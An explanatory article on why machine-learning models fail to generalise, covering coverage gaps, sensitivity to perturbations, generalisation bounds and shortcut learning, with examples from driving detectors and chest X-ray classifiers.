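# Why machine-learning models fail to generalise: gaps in feature coverage and sensitivity to small input changes

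## What does it mean for a learnt model to generalise?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The result is a learnt model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the object in it. A model generalises when it still performs well on inputs that were not used to build it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this the central aim of machine learning. Developers already have the right answers for their own examples, so a model that is right only on those is of little use.

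Generalisation matters most where a wrong output can hurt somebody, as in a car or a hospital. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give two reasons why a model may fail to generalise. Either the data used to build it lacked something that turns up in use, or the model fails when a small disturbance affects an input it would otherwise have handled. What this claim covers depends on how developers build such models and what they measure.

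### Fitting a function to examples

Most learnt models for machine perception come from supervised learning. Developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an input and each y is a label, the right answer for that input. For a stop-sign detector, x is a video frame and y gives the corners of a box around each sign; people usually draw the boxes by hand. A high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of more than six million numbers. The developers assume that some unknown function f links inputs to right answers, y = f(x), and try to find a function h that approximates f. They choose a loss, L(h(x), y), a number that is small when the output agrees with the label and grows as the two diverge. An optimisation program then adjusts the numbers inside h, its parameters, to lower the average loss over the examples. This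 procedure uses only the examples, so whether h also agrees with f on other inputs depends on what the examples were like and on the kind of function the developers chose to fit.

### Three kinds of error

A model's "error" can mean three things. Error on the development data is the average loss over the n examples used to build the model, (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). Error on new data from the same source is the expected loss, E[L(h(x), y)], on a fresh example from the distribution P that supplied the development data, such as a new frame from the same cameras, roads and weather. Error in the operating domain, the full range of conditions where the model has to work, is the expected loss on an example from Q, the mix of inputs in actual use.

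A model with a low error on its development data and a high error on new data from the same source has overfitted, meaning that its parameters match accidental features of the particular examples. A model can avoid overfitting and still have a high error in the operating domain because P and Q differ, which machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with almost no shift: a factory that inspects silicon wafers for dents, where the products and camera sensors are the same in development and in use. Developers cannot keep conditions the same in this way on a public road.

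Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the difference for driving. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 images, all taken on clear days, from a collection called BDD100K. They then tested them on further clear-day images from the same collection and on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC. Their score, mAP50, needs a word of explanation. Precision is the share of a detector's reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. Average precision summarises how well precision holds up as recall rises, and mAP is the mean of that figure over the classes of object. The "50" means that a box counts as correct when the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A perfect detector scores 1. These are the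 results for YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-day score of the five:

| Test images | Number of images | Cars, buses, trucks and people | Cars only | Buses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, same source | 3,563 | 0.682 | 0.831 | 0.623 |
| Fog | 490 | 0.688 | 0.826 | 0.693 |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.517 | 0.784 | 0.299 |
| Snow | 496 | 0.516 | 0.835 | 0.260 |
| Night | 487 | 0.317 | 0.652 | 0.139 |

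If a team had set a pass mark of 0.65, this detector would pass on new data from the same source. At night it scores less than half the pass mark, and its night score on buses is nearly four-fifths lower than its clear-day score. The other four detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their scores at night, so the weakness isn't specific to one design. The bus figures are less reliable because the night images contain only 57 buses and the fog images only 23. The clear-weather and bad-weather images also come from different collections, so the weather isn't the only difference between the rows. The fog result suggests that the change of collection alone lowered scores only a little, but it is hard to be sure without clear-day images from ACDC.

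Data from the same camera on the same road can still behave like data from two sources. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) took three traffic-sign recognisers that scored between 90% and 94% (mAP50) on still images from Indian roads and ran them on video, most of it from the recordings that the stills came from. The scores fell to between 60% and 70%. Frames with severe glare or motion blur had been removed from the stills but remained in the video. Those frames do not account for the whole drop, because one of the four videos (4,413 of the 50,732 frames) came from elsewhere and included signs of unfamiliar shape or of types outside the training set. But removing the frames with glare and blur had clearly made the still-image test easier than recognising signs in the full video.

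A single figure for the whole operating domain can also hide poor performance at night behind good performance during the day. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey by Ashmore and colleagues that supplied the initial basis for AMLAS, criticises developers for reporting only an aggregate error, which makes it hard to tell how much each kind of deviation contributes.

### Three data sets, one of them secret

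Because the first kind of error is such a poor guide to the third, developers need data that they have not fitted the model to. Hawkins and colleagues ask for three separate sets. Developers build the model with development data. This includes what most papers call training data, which fixes the parameters, and validation data, which guides choices such as network size or when to stop training. The same team keeps internal test data out of the fitting and uses it to judge candidate models and pick one. Verification data is used only when the team considers a model fit for release, and the developers do not see it.

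A second held-back set is needed because picking the best model on the internal test data makes that data unreliable as a measure of the chosen model. For example, if twenty candidates would each be right on 90% of new images and are all tested on the same 1,000, chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point either way. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 91.8% on average, nearly two points above its true accuracy. Real candidates tend to make similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Mucsányi and colleagues go further, arguing that a test set no longer measures generalisation properly once anyone makes a decision based on test results, whether their own or other people's. On that strict view, the public benchmarks that whole research fields compete on have long been part of development.

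Hawkins and colleagues worry that developers who can see the verification data may fit the model to individual failures in it. A developer who learns that the detector missed a sign behind a branch in one frame can add that frame to the development data and fit a model that gets it right. The score improves, but the detector may be no better with branches in general, and the test has lost the one case that would have revealed this. If the verification data is hidden, developers have to deal with the whole class of failures. Hawkins and colleagues think the strictness of the separation should depend on how critical the model is. Taking the development and verification data from different hospitals may be enough, for example, or the work may need separate teams or even separate organisations.

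Verification data also has a different make-up. Paterson and colleagues want it to be realistic but to contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, and they do not require it to be balanced. Testing on such data is therefore closer to a search for the conditions under which the model fails, and the score does not estimate the model's average error in use.

### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The car's camera feeds frames to a detector, and a separate decision component uses the detections to control the brakes. Missing a sign can send the car into a junction at speed, and detecting one that isn't there can make it stop abruptly in front of other traffic. They derive three requirements from these risks. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign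 is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They combine these into one measurable target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The figures are illustrative, and the paper does not report a trial of a real detector.

The requirement is only 95% per frame because the camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, giving the decision component several chances to notice it. If misses were independent, three in a row would happen once in 8,000 times. But misses caused by fog are not independent, because the fog is present in every frame of the approach. The target of 0.90 therefore has to hold in each road condition as well as on average.

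To say which conditions, one needs the idea of a feature: a property of an input or its setting that bears on the right answer or on how well the model performs. Fog is a feature, and so is damage to the sign. (Machine-learning papers also use the word for quantities that a network computes internally. That is a different sense; Mucsányi and colleagues, too, treat features as belonging to the data and not to the model.) A feature together with the range of values it can take in the operating domain is a dimension of variability. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six:

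- rain, from none to high in four steps
- fog, in the same four steps
- glare, either absent or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60
- ambient light, which may be normal, bright or dark
- obscuration of the sign: none, 10% or 50%
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

Even this coarse scheme allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A coverage gap is a value or combination that occurs in the operating domain but is absent or very rare in the development data. A dark road with heavy fog and a half-hidden sign is a likely example.

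A perturbation is a small change to an input that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as faint speckle from the camera's sensor or a slight blur. If x is the original frame and x′ the changed one, then f(x′) = f(x), because the stop sign is still a stop sign and in the same place. But h(x′) may be wrong even if h(x) was right. A model has high sensitivity if its output or loss changes a good deal under perturbations, and it is robust if they hold steady. Hawkins and colleagues sometimes use "robustness" more loosely, to cover flooded roads and failed sensors as well, so which kind of failure they mean is unclear from the word alone.

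### The claim about two causes

Six researchers at the University of York (Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli) wrote AMLAS. It is for safety engineers and machine-learning developers who have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before the model goes into service. According to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Paterson first presented the method at a workshop in New York in February 2020, and experts from industry and academia reviewed it before publication.

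In the stage on model verification, Hawkins and colleagues write that failures to generalise can come from "a lack of feature coverage in the development data" or from poor robustness to "perturbations which may be considered to be noise". By noise they mean a small change to a sample that "meets the performance specification in the absence of such noise".

A failure counts as a noise failure only if the model was right on the same sample without the noise. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 950 of 1,000 clean frames, but in only 890 after someone adds faint speckle to every frame. The noisy set has 110 misses. If these include the 50 frames the detector missed when they were clean, only the other 60 are noise failures. The 50 need another explanation, which might be a coverage gap.

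To apply the condition, we first have to define success on a single frame, for instance as a box that places the sign within 1.2 metres of its actual position. A mean average precision of 0.90 can't serve as that definition because it describes a whole set of frames.

Hawkins and colleagues also say only that failures "can be" due to these causes, which leaves room for others, such as wrong labels or overfitting, which they discuss elsewhere in the guidance. They give no experiment or citation to support the sentence, and Paterson and colleagues do not repeat it in their 2025 account of verification. The distinction is best treated as a working one, drawn by people with experience of the problem, that needs to be tested against evidence from elsewhere.

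## Why would missing coverage and sensitivity be the two main causes?

Hawkins and colleagues give no reason for picking out these two causes. A theorem from learning theory, the mathematical study of when models generalise, comes close to providing one. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) proved that the gap between a model's loss on its development data and its loss on new data is at most the sum of two terms, one measuring how sensitive the model is and the other how well the development data fills the space of possible examples. These terms match the two causes in AMLAS less closely than they appear to.

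### A bound in two terms

Take the set of all labelled examples z = (x, y) and divide it into K cells, C₁ to C_K, which do not overlap and leave nothing out. For the stop-sign detector, one cell might hold every correctly labelled frame with light rain, no fog and an undamaged sign. The developers have to fix the cells before they look at the data. The theorem needs four more symbols:

- n is the number of development examples, which are independent draws from a distribution P.
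- M is the largest value the loss can take.
- ε is the most by which the loss on a development example can differ from the loss on any other point in the same cell.
- δ is the chance we accept of drawing an unlucky sample for which the guarantee fails.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|loss on new data from P − loss on development data| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The number ε is small if, within each cell that contains a development example, the model does about equally well on every point. It therefore measures sensitivity to small changes only if the cells are small enough for their points to count as variants of one another. The square root, which I will call the sampling term, depends on the number of cells and the number of examples, but not on the model.

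Two artificial models show the smallest and largest values of ε. Xu and Mannor describe a majority vote, which gives every input in a region the label that most of the development examples there have. Its answer never varies within a region, so ε is zero and only the sampling term remains. A lookup table returns the stored label for each development example and a wrong answer for every other input. Its loss is zero on the development data and M on new data, so ε equals M and collecting more examples does not help.

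### Why the bound holds

Let pᵢ be the probability that a new example from P falls in cell i, nᵢ the number of development examples in that cell, and aᵢ the model's average loss over the whole cell. The true loss is then Σ pᵢaᵢ. Xu and Mannor compare it with the development loss through an intermediate quantity, Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ, which uses each cell's true average loss but weights the cell by its share of the development examples.

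Each cell has the same weight in the development loss as in the intermediate quantity. The two differ only because the development loss uses the losses on particular examples, while the intermediate quantity uses cell averages. Each example's loss is within ε of the loss at every point in its cell, so it is within ε of the cell's average. The two quantities therefore differ by at most ε.

The intermediate quantity and the true loss use the same cell averages with different weights. No average exceeds M, so the difference is at most M Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n|. The next step is to show that the sample's shares are unlikely to differ much from the true ones. The sum of the deviations is twice the largest amount by which the sample over-represents any group of cells, so it reaches λ only if some group is over-represented by at least λ/2. For any one group, the chance of this is at most exp(−nλ²/2). There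 are 2^K possible groups, so the chance that it happens for at least one of them is at most 2^K exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem. The K ln 2 inside it comes from the number of groups, 2^K.

The sampling term is large unless there are very many examples. For K = 16,856 (the number of cells in one grid of road-sign conditions), M = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.48 with 100,000 examples and about 0.15 with 1,000,000. With 12,424 examples, as many as the clear-day detectors of the previous section had, it is 1.37, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than nine million examples. The confidence level hardly matters, because δ contributes only about 9 of the 23,377 in the numerator.

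The bound is weaker for video, because successive frames are not independent. Xu and Mannor also proved a version of the bound for data in which each example depends on the one before, provided the dependence fades quickly. In that version, the sampling term shrinks as the inverse fourth root of n, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much.

### When use differs from development

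The sampling term allows only for accidents of sampling, which fade as the sample grows, so it does not yet capture what Hawkins and colleagues mean by a coverage gap. If all 16,856 cells were equally likely, 100,000 random draws would leave about 45 of them empty, and a million draws would almost certainly fill them all. But no amount of data from clear days will fill the cells for night driving. The theorem leaves this problem out because Xu and Mannor assume that the new examples also come from P. They conjectured that a similar bound would hold for mildly mismatched data, with an extra term for the size of the mismatch.

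We can derive a simple version for a shifted operating domain from the same cells. Let qᵢ be the share of actual use that falls in cell i, and let Lᵢ be the average development loss in that cell. If the cell contains at least one development example, the model's loss there in use is at most Lᵢ + ε. If it contains none, all we know is that the loss is at most M. Adding up the cells gives

loss in use ≤ Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ + ε) over the covered cells + M × (share of use in uncovered cells).

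There is no sampling term here because we have taken the shares qᵢ as known. It comes back if developers have to estimate them.

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, 95% of use falls in covered cells, the development loss is 0.01 in each of them, and ε is 0.02. The bound is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.0785. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the 5% of use outside the covered cells. Halving ε lowers the bound to 0.069. Covering the remaining 5% equally well lowers it to 0.03, a reduction about five times as large.

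Which of the two causes matters more depends on the numbers. If ε were 0.2, the bound would be 0.2495. Halving ε would lower it to 0.1545, while filling the coverage gap would lower it only to 0.21. With the original ε of 0.02, halving ε lowers the bound more than filling the gap does when less than about 1% of use is uncovered.

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reports a bound of much the same form, which Mansour and Schain proved in 2014 for models used on data that differ from their development data. They weight each region of inputs by its share in a sample from use. Within each region, they use the largest development loss instead of the average used in the simple version, and they use the maximum loss M wherever the region has no development examples with a given label. Their bound keeps the ε and adds a sampling term.

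We use M for an uncovered cell because we don't know how the model will do there, not because we expect it to fail. The clear-day detector in the previous section had no development images from fog or night, yet its score held up in fog and fell by more than half at night. This kind of bound treats the two conditions the same. It can show how much of the operating domain developers know nothing about, but not how badly the model will do there.

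### What the bounds come to for real networks

The number of cells, K, becomes enormous when each cell is a small box in the space of pixel values. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses boxes with sides one-tenth of a pixel's range. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which gives 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. For a high-definition colour frame, the exponent would be over six million. No data set could be large enough to make the sampling term small when K is that large.

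Kawaguchi and colleagues removed most of the dependence on K, a problem that Xu and Mannor had left open. They proved that the number of cells actually containing development examples, T, can take K's place, while K itself survives only inside a logarithm. Their sampling term is

M × [(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n].

Real data tends to clump, so T can be far below K. One experiment on standard image collections used 100 cells, defined by projecting the images onto three random directions. Fewer than 30 cells contained any of the roughly 60,000 examples.

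However, the gain depends on K being very large. With 100 cells, 30 of them occupied, and δ = 0.01, the old sampling term is about 0.05 and the new one is about 0.18. For the road-sign grid with 100,000 examples, the new term is smaller only if the data occupies fewer than about 200 of the 16,856 cells.

A data set that leaves more cells empty gets a better guarantee because Kawaguchi and colleagues also assume that new examples come from P. A large random sample from P misses only cells that together have low probability under P, so those cells add little to the expected loss. If the model is used on data from a different distribution, the same cells may be common, and the bound gives no protection.

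The other term, ε, turns out to be harder to control. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, tested the bounds on 20 image classifiers, all developed on the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They picked 10,000 images at random from ImageNet's separate validation set and assigned each training image to the nearest one, which made 10,000 cells with about 128 training images each. Their loss was 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the expected loss is simply the error rate and any bound above 1 is empty. These are the results for five of the models:

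| Model | Error on validation images | Worst-case bound | Average-sensitivity bound | Cell-average bound | Cell average without sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 | 0.310 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 0.239 | 1.431 | 0.743 | 0.546 | 0.246 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.231 | 1.393 | 0.673 | 0.522 | 0.227 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 0.177 | 1.337 | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.183 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 0.551 | 0.444 | 0.163 |

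The worst-case bound, a slightly sharper form of the one from Kawaguchi and colleagues, was above 1 for all 20 models. With a loss of 0 or 1, ε can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 if any cell contains a training image that the model gets right and another image that it gets wrong. Taking the worst case separately in each cell and then averaging over the cells lowered the bound by at most 0.004, so practically every cell contained such a pair.

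Than and colleagues also proved that this can happen even to the best possible classifier. In some problems the classes overlap, so identical or nearly identical inputs can belong to different classes. Even an ideal classifier must then get some examples wrong that are very close to ones it gets right, so ε is 1. Developers therefore can't always fix a large ε by making the model less sensitive.

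Than and colleagues got bounds below 1 by replacing the worst case with averages. Their average-sensitivity bound uses the mean difference in loss between a training image and other points in its cell. Their cell-average bound uses only the average loss in each cell. Across the 20 models, the average-sensitivity bound ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 and the cell-average bound from 0.44 to 0.63. The sampling term accounts for about 0.3 of each figure. A model can evidently be erratic at a few points in every cell and still generalise well, so average sensitivity is a better guide to the error rate than worst-case sensitivity.

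But the close agreement in the last column of the table is partly circular. Nobody can compute the true average loss in a cell, so Than and colleagues estimated it from the 50,000 validation images. The error rates they compare it with come from the same images. The cell average is the validation error in each cell, reweighted by the number of training images there. It comes to 0.310, close to the validation error of 0.302, mostly because the training and validation images are spread over the cells in similar proportions. The average-sensitivity figures have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they also include the model's mistakes on validation images.

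Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, tried to avoid this by computing a bound from the training images alone. They replaced ε with a term that depends on how evenly the examples are spread over the cells, used 200 cells, and got bounds below 1 for 30 networks with up to 645 million parameters. Depending on how they drew the cells, the bound on the error rate was between 39.6% and 49.8% for ResNet50 V1 and between 37.0% and 47.2% for ResNet101 V1. The gap between the bound and the training error is the same for both networks, 26.5 points with the best cells and 36.7 with the worst, because nothing in that part of the formula depends on what the model does.

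The lookup table is a counterexample. Its training error is zero, so the formula would guarantee an error rate of at most 36.7% on new images, but the table gets every new image wrong. The proof fixes the trained model and then wrongly treats the training images as fresh random draws, although the model was fitted to those images. The bound does not hold for trained models in general. Without a term for the model's behaviour between its development examples, it cannot separate learning from memorising.

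Other recent work keeps that term. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends the two-step proof to predictions about the nodes and links of a graph. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses a relaxed version, also by Xu and Mannor, to handle inputs outside a bounded region. This version allows the condition on ε to fail for some of the development examples, each of which adds M/n to the bound. If M is 1, and the condition holds with ε = 0.02 for 95% of the examples and fails for the other 5%, the two parts add up to 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069. A small share of very sensitive examples therefore raises the bound about as much as an equal share of uncovered use.

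### Are there other causes?

A theorem that splits the gap into two parts cannot show that missing coverage and sensitivity are the main causes, because that depends on how often each kind of failure occurs. The gap can also be split in other ways. Learning theorists have bounded it by the richness of the family of functions that a model comes from, or by how much the model changes when one development example is left out. Redko and colleagues report a bound for weighted votes among classifiers that has a separate term for use outside the range of the development data, much like the term for uncovered cells. Its other terms concern how often the classifiers disagree and how often they are wrong together, and none covers sensitivity to input changes. Missing coverage seems to appear however one splits the gap, whereas sensitivity is one of several ways to describe failures where there is data.

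The theorem is still useful for testing rival causes, since we can ask whether each would show up in one of its terms.

**Overfitting** is already covered by the theorem's two terms. The lookup table is an extreme case, where the whole gap is in ε. A less extreme model that fits accidental patterns in its development examples will be right on those examples and wrong on some of their neighbours, which also raises ε. Having few examples per cell also makes the sampling term large.

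AMLAS's wording does not cover overfitting as easily. An overfitted detector may miss a stop sign in a new frame with no added noise, even when the development data includes every listed feature and covers the weather in that frame well. Overfitting is therefore a third cause in AMLAS's terms, unless "noise" is stretched to mean every difference between two frames in the same cell.

Xu and Mannor also proved that an algorithm generalises, in the limit of ever more data, if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness is defined by comparing the average loss on the development sample with the average loss on nearly all other samples of the same size. The definition does not involve cells or the closeness of examples, so it is almost a restatement of generalisation and does not support the idea that all overfitting is sensitivity to small changes.

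**Wrong labels** fit these two causes only in part. If the people drawing the boxes skipped every stop sign more than half hidden, a detector could learn to ignore such signs consistently. Its measured loss on the development data would be low, the cells for hidden signs would be full, and small changes to a frame would not change its answer, but it would still miss the signs. The theorem's guarantee concerns agreement with labels like those in the development data, and here those labels are wrong.

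The bound for shifted use can account for wrong labels with an extra term. If 3% of the labels in every covered cell are wrong, the development loss against the right labels may be up to 0.03 higher than the measured loss, and the bound in the earlier example rises from 0.0785 to 0.107. Systematic labelling mistakes are a separate cause of failure, but scattered ones can look like sensitivity, because a flexible model may memorise them and give a wrong answer on one frame amid right answers on similar frames.

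**A changed relation between input and label** is harder to assign to either cause. Redko and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the task. Their example of the second is a mailbox whose messages stay the same while the job changes from detecting spam to detecting hoaxes. Similarly, a road authority might decide that a stop sign under a canvas hood no longer applies during roadworks, so the same images would need a different label.

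Because the cells contain labelled examples, relabelling a frame moves it to a different cell. That cell may well be empty, so this is technically a coverage gap. In practice it is very unlike one, because a list of features such as rain, fog and damage would show nothing missing, and adding frames with the old labels would only reinforce the wrong answer.

Mansour and Schain use a separate parameter, λ, to limit how far the mix of labels in a region may shift between development and use. The mix stays the same at λ = 0 and may change without limit at λ = 1. If all the development examples in a region have one label and the largest loss is 0.01, then with λ = 0.05 and M = 1 the loss used in the bound for that region is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. This is nearly six times as high, although neither the inputs nor the model's sensitivity has changed. I would count this shift in labels as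 a separate cause, because finding and repairing it both require new labels.

**Leakage of test data** into development inflates a model's test score but does not cause the model to fail in use. If 200 of 1,000 test frames are copies of development frames, and a detector gets all the copies right but only 80% of the others, it scores 84% on the test and 80% on new frames from the same source. The model has not deteriorated, but a team that does not know about the copies could spend a long time looking for a coverage gap or an unusual sensitivity to explain the four-point drop.

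## Why does a model fail where its data has a gap?

The bounds in the previous section assume the largest possible loss for a cell with no development examples. A trained model still gives an answer for every input in such a cell, and something other than examples from that cell must determine the answer.

Two functions that agree on the development examples have the same development loss, however much they differ elsewhere, so the loss cannot determine how a model behaves in a gap. Which function the optimisation program ends up with depends on the network's design, the starting values of its parameters and the way the program adjusts them. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting preference for some functions over others an inductive bias. Every learner needs such a bias, but none helps on every problem. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and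 colleagues, 2024) cites the "no free lunch" theorem that, without prior knowledge, all statistical learners generalise equally well when averaged over all possible distributions. A bias that improves generalisation in the gaps of one problem will therefore worsen it in those of another.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model has to tell two kinds of object apart and receives two numbers for each picture. The first number describes the object's shape and is 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second. The other describes the background and is 3 or −3, larger because the background fills more of the picture. In the development data the two numbers always have the same sign, so only the inputs (1, 3) and (−1, −3) occur. The model computes a score, w₁ × shape + w₂ × background, which should be 1 for the first kind of object and −1 for the second.

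Any pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits this data perfectly. The table shows three such pairs, with their scores on a familiar picture and on a picture of the first kind of object in front of the other kind's background. The correct score is 1 for both pictures.

| Weights (shape, background) | Sum of squared weights | Score on (1, 3) | Score on (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
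| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0.333) | 0.111 | 1 | −1 |

The usual training method, gradient descent, reaches the weights in the middle row if both weights start at zero. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, note that from this starting point it finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. That happens in this example because each step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 3). The fit is perfect at (0.1, 0.3), where the loss is zero and training stops.

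The background then counts nine times as much as the shape, because its weight and its size are each three times as large. On the unfamiliar picture the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. This is close to the −1 that the model gives to ordinary objects of the second kind, so the output shows little sign of uncertainty. The failure depends on the relative size of the two features. If the background number also had size 1, the score would be 0, and if it had size one-third, the score would be 0.8 and the model would be right.

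Adding a million more pictures of the two familiar types would not rule out any of the solutions, but one correctly labelled example of (1, −3) would rule out all of them except (1, 0). That solution also gives the right answer for the fourth combination, (−1, 3), even if the training data contains no example of it.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind of gap is a feature value that is missing from the training data. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear days saw no night images in training, and their scores fell by at least half at night. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites speech recognisers with a word error rate of 4% for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian English, and attributes the difference to bias in the training data. In this case, Indian English may have been scarce in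 the data rather than absent.

In a missing combination, every value occurs somewhere in the data, but some values never occur together. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image labeller on photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, "cow" was among its top labels, with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, none of its top five labels mentioned an animal, and all were about water, the shore or the absence of people. Missing combinations are by far the most common kind of gap because the number of possible combinations is the product of the number of values in each dimension. The stop-sign detector's six dimensions have only 21 values in total but 1,728 combinations.

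A model can fail on a rare group that is present in the data because the group has too little weight in the average loss. Suppose 1% of the development frames for a self-driving car show night scenes, and training can produce either of two models. The first is wrong on 2% of day frames and 40% of night frames, an average of 2.38%. The second is wrong on 2.5% of day frames and 2% of night frames, an average of about 2.5%. Training on the average loss favours the first model, although most people would prefer to ride in a car that uses the second.

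*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports weak groups of this kind in a hip-fracture detector that doctors might have considered nearly perfect. The detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Rarity cannot fully explain these lower rates, because subtle fractures are hard to see however many the data contains, and the detector found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which were rarer than cervical ones.

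The fourth kind of gap involves a feature that nobody recorded. Developers can check their data for gaps only in features that they have listed and that someone has recorded for each example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter in medical imaging do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about properties of the image signal, which clinical records leave out. An unrecorded feature can have missing values, missing combinations or rare groups like any other. This kind therefore overlaps with the other three, but the usual check for gaps will not reveal it.

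### How a missing combination becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the development data because two features occur together there, and fails where they don't. In the worked example, the weight on the background is a shortcut. Only a picture whose shape and background didn't match could have raised the loss of the background rule, and the data had none.

The best-known story about a model learning a shortcut is probably untrue. In the story, an army trained a network to spot tanks among trees, but it learnt to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about whether the network had learnt the weather, the time of day or the darkness of the prints. It finds no original report. A 1992 version quoted in *Detecting Tanks* already calls the story a legend, though Piratla retells it as fact. The collection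 also corrects a popular tale about a network that recognised wolves by the snow around them. The network's makers had trained a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

Hospitals provide better evidence. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained a neural network on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

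The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ranked patients only by hospital, and its AUC on the two-hospital test was 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia, so knowing the hospital is enough to correctly rank most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of images from both places, helped by the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner of the picture.

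To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those patients who came from each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
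| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well everywhere. As the rates moved apart, the network's score rose on the familiar hospitals and fell on Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 in the middle row).

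The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana arose mainly because the shortcut had inflated the test score. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so it ranked patients at Indiana at least as well as it did within either hospital it was trained on. A hospital that bought the system expecting 0.931 would still get worse performance than it expected.

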